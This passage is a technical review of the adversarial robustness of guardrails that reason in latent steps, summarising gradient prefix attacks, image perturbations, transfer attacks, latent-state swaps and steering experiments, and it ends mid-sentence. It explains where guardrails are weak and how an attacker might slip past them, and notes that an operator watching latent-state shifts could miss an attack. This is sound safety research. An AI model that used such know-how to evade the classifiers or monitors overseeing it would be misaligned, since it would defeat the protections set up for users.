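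Writing out occasional tokens may be enough to make latent reasoning more robust to noise. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces VITAL, a model that reasons mostly in latent steps but writes out the most informative tokens, many of them numbers. In a similar noise test on Llama-3.2-1B, VITAL kept more of its accuracy than Coconut. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) likewise argues that errors can accumulate in latent states because nothing ties those states to discrete symbols. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern about looped transformers, language models that pass their hidden states through the same block of layers several times. Feeding each loop's output straight into the next can amplify perturbations as the number of loops grows.

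An attacker's text stays in the context, unlike noise in a hidden state. Choosing a word may remove a small error from the state that the model passes on, but the model can attend to the attacker's text again at every later step. The theorem about written chains does not cover this case.

The formula for latent chains also treats each state as depending only on the previous one, but CoLaGuard and REALGUARD can attend to the original text at every latent step, which should help them recover from random errors. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) found that noise in the starting state reduced refusals in looped models that only carried their state forward, while models that reread the prompt on every loop were robust. Rereading helps much less when the attacker wrote the prompt.

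### Chances to notice a mistake

Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer written chain of reasoning lets a model reconsider an early misleading signal, and that compressing the chain into a few vectors may prevent this. This is their interpretation of their results, and they did not test it separately.

Written reasoning allows some correction, but less than one might expect from the argument. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models with 7 to 671 billion parameters all sometimes recovered from errors inserted into their reasoning. In some cases they did so by writing that they should double-check a step. But the errors meaningfully reduced the accuracy of every model except R1, a large reasoning model from DeepSeek.

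Latent models can also learn to correct themselves. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a model whose latent state was randomly corrupted during training, so it could do well only by detecting and repairing wrong values. Those values were discrete, which probably made errors easier to recognise than they would be in a continuous vector. Sai and colleagues describe no such deliberate corruption in CoLaGuard's training, and neither do Liu and colleagues in REALGUARD's.

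The best evidence on what a guardrail might lose by reasoning in hidden states comes from *Reflect-Guard* (2026), which trained a version of Llama Guard 3 to write an analysis of any adversarial techniques in a prompt before giving its verdict. This model caught 7.6 percentage points more of the harmful adversarial inputs than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from writing the analysis before each verdict and how much comes from having learned to write it. A latent guardrail could keep the second part.

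Switching to latent reasoning may also sacrifice little error correction, because GPT-4o already had the correct labels when it wrote GuardReasoner's training rationales. Those rationales presumably contain few mistakes that are later corrected, so a guardrail that imitates them can produce hundreds of tokens without having learned to correct its own errors.

### Attacks on the text models

Chen and colleagues tested five latent reasoning models on samples of 100 to 300 questions from the arithmetic benchmarks GSM8K, SVAMP and MultiArith. They compared these models with two that reason in words, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

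In the white-box test, Chen and colleagues used gradients to search for a prefix of three or five tokens that would make the model answer a question wrongly. The prefix was not supposed to change the question's meaning, so they had a separate language model check whether it could alter the correct answer. The checker flagged at most about 2% of the three-token prefixes for any model and benchmark, and none of the five-token ones.

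On GSM8K, five-token prefixes cut CODI's accuracy from 56.00% to 3.89%, Llama-3.2-1B's from 40.67% to 25.33%, and the DeepSeek model's from 77.33% to 61.44%. The table gives the share of clean accuracy retained under attack. Its last column comes from a black-box test that put irrelevant facts before the question.

| Model | Reasoning | Base model | Clean accuracy (%) | With five-token prefix (%) | Share retained, prefix | Share retained, irrelevant facts |
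|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Written | – | 40.67 | 25.33 | 62% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Written | – | 77.33 | 61.44 | 79% | 86% |
| CODI | Latent | Llama-3.2-1B | 56.00 | 3.89 | 7% | 64% |
| CoLaR | Latent | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27.33 | 0.22 | 1% | 32% |
| RoT | Latent | Qwen3-VL-2B | 24.33 | 4.22 | 17% | 47% |
| PCCoT | Latent | GPT-2 | 48.33 | 1.11 | 2% | 44% |
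| SIM-CoT | Latent | GPT-2 | 42.67 | 0.89 | 2% | 40% |

The results on the other two benchmarks are similar. With five-token prefixes, the latent models retained 0% to 23% of their clean accuracy, while the models that reason in words retained 64% to 97%. The most informative comparisons are between CODI and Llama-3.2-1B and between CoLaR and the DeepSeek model, because each pair shares a base model. CODI was more accurate than Llama before the attack and far less accurate after it. The table has no written-reasoning counterpart for RoT or the two models built on GPT-2. The size of the gap also depends on whether the gradient search works as well against a written chain as against a few vectors, which can't be determined from these results alone.

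The black-box test used a fixed pool of 30 statements, each containing a number, such as "A week has 7 days". Because the pool was fixed, the test provides little evidence about adaptive attackers. The table's last column gives the average over all 30 statements, counting only questions that the model normally answered correctly.

When the attacker has no access to the weights, the gap between CODI and Llama falls from 55 percentage points in the white-box test to 9, which removes most of CODI's apparent disadvantage. The gap between CoLaR and the DeepSeek model remains large, falling from 79 points to 53. Chen and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly with each of the 30 statements in the pool. This better reflects an attacker who can try all 30 and needs only one to work. The models that reason in words also did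 much better on this measure.

Numbers in the attack prefixes account for much of CODI's loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, 70.06% of the five-token prefixes that the search found for CODI contained numbers, compared with 0.93% for Llama. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using numerical tokens, CODI's accuracy under attack rose from 7.78% to 26%. The 7.78% figure matches CODI's result with three-token prefixes, so the ban probably applied to prefixes of that length. If so, CODI retained 14% of its clean accuracy when numbers were allowed and 46% when they were barred, while Llama retained 74% under an unrestricted attack of the same length. Barring numbers would then close about half of the gap between the two models.

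One example suggests how this happens. Chen and colleagues translated CODI's latent vectors into their nearest words and found that a numerical prefix had filled them with extra numbers, while a prefix without numbers had left them almost unchanged. CODI may be treating stray numbers as quantities in the problem, which would be a more specific weakness than a general sensitivity of continuous vectors.

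### Attacks on the image models

The other three latent models, LVR, Monet and SkiLa, answer questions about pictures. All three build on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reasons in words and served as the baseline. The white-box attack could change each colour value in a picture by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change almost invisible to a person. Each cell below gives accuracy before and after the attack, with the share of accuracy retained in brackets.

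| Model | Reasoning | V\* | MMVP | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Written | 42.00 → 8.67 (21%) | 72.67 → 10.89 (15%) | 56.00 → 18.33 (33%) |
| LVR | Latent | 72.00 → 0.33 (0.5%) | 70.67 → 3.33 (5%) | 62.00 → 11.33 (18%) |
| Monet | Latent | 70.00 → 3.33 (5%) | 68.67 → 3.78 (6%) | 59.00 → 8.67 (15%) |
| SkiLa | Latent | 73.00 → 6.33 (9%) | 68.67 → 1.78 (3%) | 55.00 → 5.00 (9%) |

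The latent models did worse on all three benchmarks, but the baseline also did very badly. Written reasoning protected the text models far better than it protected Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probably because pixels are almost continuous, so an attacker can make many tiny changes to an image and steer the model before it has written anything. An attacker of a text guardrail has to change whole tokens, so the text experiments are a better guide to how robust text guardrails are.

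The failures may also have different causes. Chen and colleagues found that latent vectors had little influence on the image models' answers, so these attacks probably worked mainly in some other way. If so, the image results are weak evidence that latent vectors amplify an attack.

Unlike the attack, random noise hurt the latent models less than it hurt the baseline, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When Chen and colleagues changed every colour value by 4 in a random direction, the latent models kept more of their correct answers on average than the baseline did on all three benchmarks. On V\*, for example, they kept 95% to 98%, compared with 92% for the baseline. A model can therefore tolerate noise better than another model and still be easier to attack, so there is reason for caution about the noise tests on GPT-2 and Llama.

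Chen and colleagues also tried an image attack that used only the model's answer probabilities and improved the image by trial and error. It reduced LVR's accuracy on MMVP from about 71% to 57% after 50 queries and 49% after 300, compared with 3% under the white-box attack. For this model, at least, hiding the gradients made the attack much weaker, even though the attacker could still adapt.

An attacker without access to the target's weights could prepare the attack on a similar model whose weights are public. In tests, the results varied widely. On V\*, perturbations made for SkiLa reduced Monet's accuracy to zero on questions that all the models normally answered correctly, but on MMVP, Monet still got 97.37% of such questions right. Chen and colleagues suspect that image size contributes to the variation, since the pictures in V\* are much larger. The experiments covered only images,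 so they don't show whether text attacks would transfer to a company's private guardrail built on the same base model as CoLaGuard.

### From arithmetic to moderation

The comparison between CODI and Llama doesn't separate the effect of latent reasoning from the effect of training data. Latent reasoning models for mathematics usually learn from narrow datasets. Zhou and colleagues trained CODI, CoLaR and SIM-CoT on GSM8K-Aug, which has 385,620 examples with rationales of about 20 tokens each, made up of equations such as "600\*30/100=180". If the models that Chen and colleagues attacked learned from similar data, it is unsurprising that stray numbers caused errors. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, by contrast, is a general-purpose model. A better baseline would be CODI's base model, trained on the same data to write out the equations.

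Training on skewed data can bias a model that reasons in latent steps. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, trained Llama 3 8B to reason this way on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was C about 75% of the time. When this model made a mistake on a balanced test, it chose C about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on balanced data. They did not train a written-reasoning model on the same skewed questions, so latent training may not make this bias any worse.

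Guardrails should suffer less from this problem. CoLaGuard, REALGUARD and GuardReasoner all learned from prose rationales that cover four moderation collections, so the arithmetic results probably overstate the gap between latent and written guardrails. Guardrails can still learn shortcuts, though, because moderation examples also repeat certain subjects and phrases.

Model size probably matters too. The text models had between 124 million and about 2 billion parameters, whereas the guardrails have between 1 and 8 billion. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) used the same kind of gradient search against classifiers of different sizes and measured how much an attacker's success increased with more computation. Extra computation generally helped the attacker less against larger models on four tasks, including one about harmlessness. Size made almost no difference on two simpler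 tasks, checking a password and comparing word lengths. An 8-billion-parameter latent guardrail is therefore likely to lose less accuracy than CODI did. GuardReasoner-8B would also benefit from its size, so the gap between the two might not shrink.

A little evidence from larger models suggests that it does shrink. Zhang and colleagues found that direct changes to the latent vectors of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rarely altered the output. The results for ALCA, the chat model defence, also suggest this. On Llama-3-8B, a standard gradient attack did about as well against ALCA's latent safety reasoning as against written safety reasoning, although an attack designed for latent steps might have shown a difference.

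Arithmetic is also unusually sensitive to errors, because one wrong intermediate value usually ruins the answer, whereas a harmful request often contains several signs of what the user wants. When Zou and colleagues repeated their noise test on ProsQA, a logic benchmark whose questions offer two possible answers, the latent model kept far more of its accuracy than on GSM8K. A safety label likewise has two values, so many small errors in a guardrail's latent vectors should leave its verdict unchanged. This would make a latent guardrail more robust than the arithmetic models, at least against undirected errors.

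However, an attacker wants a specific error, and it is less clear how having only two labels affects the difficulty of causing one. In the arithmetic test, any wrong answer counted as a success. An attacker who wants to evade a guardrail has to change "harmful" to "unharmful", which is a narrower target but also the only alternative to the correct label. Retaining 7% of clean accuracy on GSM8K also has no direct equivalent in moderation, because a guardrail choosing between two labels at random would be right half the time on a balanced test, while an arithmetic model that guessed would score close to zero.

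The arithmetic prefixes only had to leave the correct answer unchanged, whereas an attack on a guardrail must get past it and still work on the model it protects. Guardrails should therefore be harder to attack than the results suggest.

However, an attack on a guardrail could do better than these results imply, because the prefixes tested were so short. Chen and colleagues allowed only three or five tokens, and going from three to five cut CODI's accuracy in half, from 7.78% to 3.89%. Someone writing to a chatbot can usually send hundreds of tokens, and an agent's trajectory may include whole documents from outside.

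It is hard to predict whether moderation has an equivalent of CODI's weakness with numbers. The obvious candidates are words that the training data associate with harmless requests. If a guardrail's latent vectors carry evidence about intent as CODI's carry quantities, such words might disrupt them similarly. CoLaGuard mixes predicted word embeddings into its latent inputs, but this may not prevent the disruption, because it averages the embeddings instead of choosing one. A small change in the probabilities still shifts the average, whereas choosing a single word can discard the change.

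## The case that latent steps make little difference

A guardrail may compute its label while processing the input text, before the first latent step. The latent steps would then only preserve that label, and an attacker who changed it earlier would not need to interfere with them. On this view, robustness depends on the base model and its training data, and a latent-reasoning guardrail is about as easy to fool as a single-pass guardrail with the same training.

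The form of reasoning would be irrelevant only if written rationales also added little, which is a separate claim. A guardrail whose latent steps do nothing is in effect a single-pass guardrail, but several hundred tokens of written rationale could still do something that neither can.

### Guardrails with fewer steps or none

The controls for REALGUARD are relevant to both claims. Besides training GuardReasoner models further on labels alone, Liu and colleagues trained versions that continued to write rationales. The table compares both with REALGUARD by mean F1 over the three tasks.

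| Size | Labels only | Written rationales | Latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 81.50 | 82.04 | 82.69 |
| 3B | 82.98 | 82.78 | 84.41 |
| 8B | 82.95 | 83.61 | 85.02 |

Models that wrote a rationale scored at most 0.7 points higher than models that gave the label directly, and 0.2 points lower at 3B. Models that used latent steps scored slightly higher at every size. Each result comes from a single training run, and all the models started from GuardReasoner, so the table can't show what rationales contribute in the first place.

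Differences between base models and training sets have a much larger effect than latent steps. In the same evaluation, single-pass guardrails scored between 65.50 (Llama Guard 4) and 83.72 (Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B) at judging requests. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B beat REALGUARD-8B, which scored 82.82, without any reasoning. How evaluators interpret a guardrail's output can also matter more than latent steps. Qwen3Guard-Gen has a middle category for controversial texts, and its score drops from 83.72 to 76.46 if these count as harmful.

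Removing all six latent steps lowered CoLaGuard-8B's F1 by about three points, and Sai and colleagues conclude that each step contributes meaningfully. But the first two steps add 1.39 points, the next two 0.12 and the last two 1.35, a less even rise than one might expect if the guardrail built up its verdict gradually. The late jump may be partly because the model was trained with six steps.

The best evidence against the third position comes from LPG. With no latent steps, it scores 68.14% on DynaBench, which has guardrails check each conversation against an average of 13.8 rules. It scores 72.19% with ten steps and 73.48% with a larger budget, slightly above a version that reasons in text. Li and colleagues describe the version without latent steps as a direct-verdict guardrail fitted to the same data, which makes it a fairer control than a shortened CoLaGuard. The four-point gain from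 ten steps is also much larger than the variation they measured between repeated runs. Latent steps may help more on DynaBench because matching a conversation to particular rules takes more work than recognising a harmful request. Still, DynaGuard-8B, a non-reasoning guardrail twice the size of LPG, scores 71.82% on the same test.

REALGUARD's number of latent steps varies from text to text, with a minimum of one. On some sets of responses, the 8B version averages only 1.02, so it stops after the first step on nearly all of those texts. This is weak evidence that latent steps make little difference, because the number of steps the model takes is a poor guide to how many are useful. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful prompts, the 3B version averages 4.13 steps, although Liu and colleagues found that one is enough. It averages only slightly more, 4.69, on the HarmBench prompts,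 where extra steps do help.

Removing latent steps also doesn't show whether their content matters. *CALR* (2026) examines two systems that reason through compressed images of text. One needs its latent vectors to be present, but its answers barely change when the vectors contain nothing about the problem. The other barely uses its latent vectors. Its accuracy is 0.53 with them and 0.51 without, but falls to 0.01 if the part of the model that gives the answer has no access to the question. CoLaGuard could resemble the first system, in which case the three points it loses when the steps are removed would be due to missing positions rather than missing reasoning.

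Islam and colleagues tested what information LR-GUARD's latent positions hold. For each test prompt, they replaced the activations at all 32 latent positions, in every layer, with those from another prompt of similar length that LR-GUARD had classified correctly. The guardrail's confidence in the test prompt's correct label rose on average when the two prompts had the same correct label, and generally fell when their labels differed. The latent positions therefore hold information about safety that the guardrail uses. However, the experiment measured changes in probability, not how many labels flipped. LR-GUARD's latent tokens also attend to the prompt in the same forward pass as everything else, so they may only provide extra room for a summary of the prompt.

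### Three points on average, and under attack

A contribution of three points on ordinary data could be worth much more or much less against an attacker. Suppose, as a simplification, that a guardrail adds up two scores and calls a text harmful if the total is above zero:

$$s(x) = s_{\text{text}}(x) + s_{\text{latent}}(x)$$

Suppose a classifier adds two scores, one computed directly from the text and one from the latent steps. If a typical harmful prompt gets 3 from the text and 1 from the latent steps, and a total of 3 is enough to flag it, removing the latent steps doesn't change its label. On a benchmark full of such prompts, the steps seem almost useless.

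If an attacker rewrites the prompt so that the direct score falls to −0.5 but the latent score stays at 1, the total is 0.5 and the guardrail still catches the prompt. A guardrail without latent steps would have missed it, so the steps would matter far more than the benchmark suggested. If the attacker instead finds wording that leaves the direct score at 3 but lowers the latent score to −4, the prompt gets through because of the latent steps. If the rewriting lowers both scores together, the steps make little difference. Benchmark scores can't distinguish these cases because they don't show how far an attacker can move each score.

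The second case is possible even when latent states look unimportant on average. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) studied Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2 and found that a latent state's influence is often concentrated in a few directions. A random disturbance mostly misses those directions, but a gradient-guided search could find them. The attacker would still need text that moves the state in those directions, and the experiments did not test this step.

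Aswal and colleagues also show why removing latent steps is an imperfect test of their influence. On arithmetic, removing them cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. On a logic task that requires following links in a graph, Coconut's accuracy went from 98.0% to 97.8% and CODI's stayed at 80.0%. A Coconut variant trained on a partly shuffled curriculum improved on arithmetic without its latent steps, from 30.8% to 39.1%. Because a network can have several ways to reach the same answer, latent steps may influence its output even if it can reach that answer without them. The paper's tracing experiments found such an influence in the arithmetic models, including the shuffled-curriculum variant, but almost none on the graph task.

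Moderation probably falls between these extremes. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* compares arithmetic with commonsense questions, which are closer to a guardrail's task. Setting a single latent step to zero changed fewer than 10% of commonsense answers in most cases, but 10% to 20% or more of arithmetic answers for several of the models tested. Of the commonsense questions the models could solve, most were solvable after the first few steps. Larger base models were less sensitive on both tasks, which suggests a guardrail with 8 billion parameters would depend less on any one step than the small models in these experiments.

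### Steering and swapping latent states

Zhang and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, about the size of the larger guardrails. They trained each model on logic puzzles to reason either in words or in five latent steps, then interfered with that reasoning in two ways. In the steering test, they shifted the hidden states behind the reasoning until a simple classifier no longer labelled the request as malicious. If the model relied on those states, it should have begun to comply with harmful requests. In the swapping test, they replaced the model's reasoning on a multiple-choice question with its reasoning on a different one. All figures in the table are percentages.

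| Model | Steering succeeds, written | Steering succeeds, latent | Answers changed by swap, written | Answers changed by swap, latent | Accuracy with latent steps, before and after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0 | 5.0 | 52.8 | 17.9 | 60.9 → 61.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.9 | 0 | 73.1 | 7.8 | 39.7 → 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9 | 9.6 | 62.3 | 11.4 | 71.3 → 69.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 11.9 | 0 | 74.9 | 23.1 | 74.4 → 71.0 |

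Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent tokens are mostly placeholders and that the performance comes from the base model. The strongest support comes from the swaps, after which accuracy with written reasoning fell to between 24% and 43% while accuracy with latent reasoning hardly changed. The steering results are less consistent, since the difference between written and latent reasoning is large for the two Llama models and negligible for Qwen.

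Swapping latent states changed between 8% and 23% of the answers, but accuracy stayed stable because about as many wrong answers became right as right answers became wrong. A component that can change one answer in ten is still worth attacking for an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer. The swaps were random, so deliberately chosen latent states would probably have changed more answers.

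The design may understate how much latent states matter in a guardrail, for two reasons. The steering test altered only five positions in the latent case but the whole rationale in the written case. More seriously, the models had learned latent reasoning from logic puzzles, which did not train the latent states to represent harm. CoLaGuard and REALGUARD train their latent steps on safety labels, so their latent states should be more likely to affect the verdict.

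Zhang and colleagues also studied shortcuts in a second set of experiments. Besides the test with a skewed answer key, they trained Llama 3 8B on questions that came with a passage hinting at the right answer. The resulting model scored nearly 100% when the passage hinted at the right answer, 13% without a passage, and almost zero when the passage hinted at a wrong answer. A model trained without these passages scored slightly above 60% in all three conditions. The model trained with them followed wrong hints about 20% of the time after the first round of training, in which it still reasoned in words, and nearly always from the second round on, when latent steps were introduced.

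Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that latent training encourages shortcuts. But the second round also repeated the same hints, and they did not train a comparison model that kept reasoning in words. If latent states have as little influence as the swaps suggest, the model may have learned the shortcut elsewhere in the network, from data that would have taught it the same shortcut whatever form its reasoning took. A guardrail trained on data with similar regularities would then have similar blind spots with or without latent steps.

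### Attacks through the latent steps and around them

An attack can change a model's answer by corrupting its latent states or by acting directly through the text. Chen and colleagues separated these two routes in the arithmetic models whose accuracy had collapsed under attack. They saved each model's latent states for a clean question and for its attacked version, then paired each version of the question with each set of states. For comparison, they did the same with the written reasoning of Qwen3-0.6B. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K.

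| Model | Clean question, clean reasoning | Clean question, attacked reasoning | Attacked question, clean reasoning | Attacked question, attacked reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (written) | 70.67 | 35.33 | 70.33 | 32.33 |
| CoLaR | 27.33 | 1.00 | 25.33 | 0.00 |
| SIM-CoT | 42.67 | 10.67 | 23.67 | 0.67 |
| PCCoT | 48.33 | 25.00 | 30.33 | 0.33 |
| CODI | 56.00 | 33.00 | 25.67 | 2.67 |
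| RoT | 24.33 | 23.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

CoLaR's accuracy depends on its latent states. States from an attacked question ruin its answers to a clean one, and states from a clean question restore almost all of its accuracy on an attacked one. RoT's accuracy depends on the question, whichever latent states it receives. CODI's accuracy depends on both, since the attacked states alone lower it by 23.0 points and the attacked text alone by 30.3, which together account for its full loss of 53.3 points.

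These results rule out any general claim that latent steps do nothing. They also show that models that reason in text can have a vulnerable reasoning stage, since the attack on Qwen3 worked almost entirely through its written reasoning. However, the results for attacked questions with clean reasoning are somewhat optimistic, because clean reasoning often contains the answer or most of it, so inserting it partly solves the problem for the model. A real defence would have to produce good latent states from the attacked text.

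How far an attack moves the latent states is a poor guide to how much damage it does through them. Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the states for clean and attacked questions, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. On GSM8K under the white-box attack, it was 0.76 for CODI, 0.89 for CoLaR and 0.94 for RoT, compared with 0.28, 0.64 and 0.84, in the same order, between states for different questions. CoLaR's states moved less than CODI's, yet nearly all of the damage to CoLaR passed through them. An operator who watched for large shifts in a guardrail's latent states could miss such an attack.

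The results for image models come closest to showing that latent steps make little difference. LVR scored 72% on clean V\* questions whether it used its own latent states, states from the attacked picture or states set to zero. On attacked pictures it scored 0% in all three cases. SkiLa's scores also stayed the same when its latent states were changed, at 73% on clean V\* questions and 5% on attacked ones. On another benchmark, MMVP, SkiLa's states were about as similar between clean and attacked versions of a picture (0.978) as between unrelated questions (0.980), so they barely depended on the input. Setting Monet's latent states to zero lowered its score by 2 to 8 points on clean pictures and raised it by 4 to 6 points on attacked ones, which suggests that the states passed on a small part of the attack.

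*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) also reports that in each of four image models, accuracy stayed roughly the same under at least one uninformative replacement for the latent states. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports similar results for Monet when every latent state was set to the same vector, and for Mirage when the states were replaced with random noise. The only sharp decline came from setting the states of one version of Mirage close to zero, which made the model repeat itself. A sharp drop after an intervention can therefore mean that the model received an input it could not handle, which is another reason to be cautious in interpreting CoLaGuard's results with missing steps.

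Chen and colleagues suggest that the image models already favor an answer before latent reasoning starts, and that idle latent states cannot correct it. Their attack was well suited to exploiting this because it raised the score of a wrong answer at the last position before the latent steps. An attack aimed at the latent steps might have found other weaknesses, but it could have achieved little in models that don't use those steps.

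The two routes call for different defences. If attacks work through the latent states, it makes sense to stabilise those states, for instance by corrupting them during training so that the model learns to recover, or by tying them more closely to a teacher's. Perfect protection of the latent states could restore up to 25 points of accuracy for CoLaR, but it would restore only a third of a point for RoT. A guardrail like RoT needs a better base model or training on hostile texts, and changing the number or design of its latent steps would help very little.

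One could also try to make idle latent steps affect the answer, so that they can override a wrong initial judgment. Chen and colleagues recommend latent states that influence the answer and stay stable under attack. Stability is essential, because CoLaR's latent states strongly influence its answers and the model still kept at most 1% of its accuracy under the strongest text attack.

Nobody seems to have published this kind of two-by-two test for guardrails. The LR-GUARD swaps come closest. They show that a prompt can affect the label through the latent states, but they used ordinary prompts from the same test set, so they don't show whether an attacker's text can do the same. In CoLaGuard, the text can certainly affect the labels without going through the latent states, because the model can read the original text again when it writes its labels, and it gets most of them right with no latent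 steps.

Latent and explicit-reasoning guardrails may differ in robustness even if most attacks bypass the latent steps. RoT did not use its latent states and still lost nearly all its accuracy, while Qwen3, which relied on its written reasoning, kept 46%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ in much besides their form of reasoning. Still, evidence that latent steps go unused supports the first half of the third position, that latent guardrails resemble single-pass ones, but does not settle the second half.

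### CoLaGuard's diverging trajectories

Sai and colleagues respond to the charge that latent steps are placeholders by comparing CoLaGuard with a guardrail that uses plain Coconut recurrence and the same six steps. They tracked the latent states of both on WildGuardTest. The Coconut guardrail's states were nearly the same at every step, and its average states for harmful and harmless texts were already separated at the first step. CoLaGuard's states changed more from step to step, and its two averages started closer together and moved apart gradually. They take this to suggest that CoLaGuard's recurrence refines its assessment instead of preserving an early decision.

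This reading has some support. Aswal and colleagues found that latent states with little influence on the answer often stay nearly the same across steps, while influential ones change in a more structured way. By that standard, CoLaGuard's states are more likely to matter than those of the Coconut version. But CoLaGuard also mixes a newly predicted word embedding into each input, which may change the states from step to step whether or not the changes affect the label.

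A pattern in the latent states is weak evidence by itself. Aswal and colleagues trained a control model with Coconut's curriculum but replaced the recurrence with fixed, learned tokens. On the graph task, the control gradually concentrated on the right answer, the same pattern that earlier work had attributed to recurrent search. Sai and colleagues have no such control for CoLaGuard, so the gradual separation could come from the training curriculum or from the successive positions. They also plotted the trajectories with UMAP, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions and does not reliably preserve distances.

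A classifier can reach its decision before its latent states separate. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* reports that a model's output can favour an answer well before its latent states commit to it. CoLaGuard may do the same, since the part that writes the label can use the text while the latent states are still close together. It scores well without any latent steps, which suggests that this happens for most inputs.

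The Coconut version, with its nearly static states, reached a combined F1 of 81.82, against 83.78 for CoLaGuard, whose states diverge. The whole change in design, including the word embeddings and the adapter, therefore gained about two points on ordinary benchmarks. Sai and colleagues acknowledge that establishing what each latent step contributes to the decision will take more causal interventions.

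## Whether repeated hidden states amplify or dampen a perturbation

CoLaGuard, LPG and REALGUARD feed each hidden state back in as input, so a small difference in the first state could grow or fade over later steps. An attacker can cause such a difference only through the text, and the guardrail can attend to that text again at every step. Latent steps that shrink errors may therefore protect a guardrail less than expected, because the text could reintroduce the difference each time.

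### Following a change from step to step

Write $x$ for the prompt, taken as the embeddings of its tokens, and $h_k$ for the hidden state after $k$ latent steps. Each step computes the next state from both:

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x)$$

Now give the guardrail a slightly altered prompt, $x+\varepsilon$, and let $\delta_k$ be the resulting difference in the state at step $k$. For small changes, this difference evolves approximately as

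$$\delta_{k+1} = A_k\,\delta_k + B_k\,\varepsilon$$

$A_k$ and $B_k$ are Jacobians, matrices that list how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. $A_k$ describes how the step responds to the previous state, and $B_k$ describes how it responds to the prompt. The first term is the difference carried over from earlier steps, and the second is the new difference from reading the altered prompt again.

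In the simplest case, every quantity is a single number, the gain $a$ is the same at each step, and $B$ is 1. After $K$ steps,

$$\delta_K = a^K\delta_0 + \left(1 + a + \dots + a^{K-1}\right)\varepsilon$$

The table separates the two terms. The middle columns show what remains of an error present only in the starting state, as a multiple of its original size. The last two columns show the effect of a change in the prompt, as a multiple of $\varepsilon$.

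| Steps | Starting error, gain 0.8 | Starting error, gain 1.2 | Prompt change, gain 0.8 | Prompt change, gain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 2.07 | 2.95 | 5.37 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 2.99 | 3.69 | 9.93 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6.19 | 4.46 | 25.96 |
| No limit | 0 | grows forever | 5 | grows forever |

With a gain of 0.8, the update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two states closer together each time it is applied. Six steps remove about three quarters of an error in the starting state. But a change in the prompt shifts the state by $\varepsilon$ at every step, and its effect builds up to $3.69\varepsilon$ after six steps and tends towards $5\varepsilon$ with more. In a real guardrail, the starting state also comes from the prompt, so the attacker's text affects both the starting state and every later step. If the first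 reading also shifts the state by $\varepsilon$, the total effect after six steps is $3.95\varepsilon$ with a gain of 0.8 and $12.92\varepsilon$ with a gain of 1.2.

Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves a general version of this. If a looped network settles into a stable state without rereading its input, the input's influence on that state vanishes exponentially. If the network rereads the input at every loop, the starting state loses its influence but the input can keep its own. Labovich also points out that a pure contraction with no rereading is useless because it gives the same output for every input. A guardrail therefore can't be made immune to attacks by having it contract until the prompt no longer matters, because it could no longer tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

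A negative gain can also limit the build-up. Each step then tends to push the state back in the opposite direction, so successive contributions partly cancel. At a gain of −0.8, a change in the prompt adds up to only 0.41 times $\varepsilon$ after six steps.

Aswal and colleagues define each latent step as a function of the prompt and all the latent inputs so far, not just the latest one, so an old error can affect later steps directly through attention. If the gain from the latest state is 0.8 and each earlier state also contributes 0.1 of its own error, a starting error of 1 falls to 0.74 after two steps but rises to 1.24 after six. Without the contributions from earlier states, it would shrink to 0.26 after six steps.

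An attacker also cannot make $\varepsilon$ arbitrarily small, because replacing one token with another changes an embedding by a fixed and often large amount. The Jacobians may differ at the new point, so they give a good idea of where a model is sensitive but can't predict exactly how far a new wording will move the hidden states.

### If the state settles

Suppose the latent steps continued until the state stopped changing. The final state $z^*$ would satisfy $z^* = f(z^*, x)$. If the prompt changes slightly, both sides must change by the same amount:

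$$dz^* = J_z\,dz^* + J_x\,dx$$

where $J_z$ and $J_x$ are the Jacobians with respect to the state and the prompt at the settled point. Collecting the $dz^*$ terms gives

$$\frac{dz^*}{dx} = (I - J_z)^{-1}J_x$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the scalar example, this is $1/(1-0.8) = 5$, the limit in the table. If the step is a contraction that shrinks every distance between states to at most a fraction $q$, then

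$$\left\|\frac{dz^*}{dx}\right\| \le \frac{\|J_x\|}{1-q}$$

This bound is attractive as a guarantee because it does not depend on the number of steps, but it weakens quickly as $q$ approaches 1. The factor $1/(1-q)$ is 5 when $q$ is 0.8, 20 when $q$ is 0.95 and 100 when $q$ is 0.99.

A state can also settle without the step being a contraction in this sense. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, illustrates the difference with the matrix

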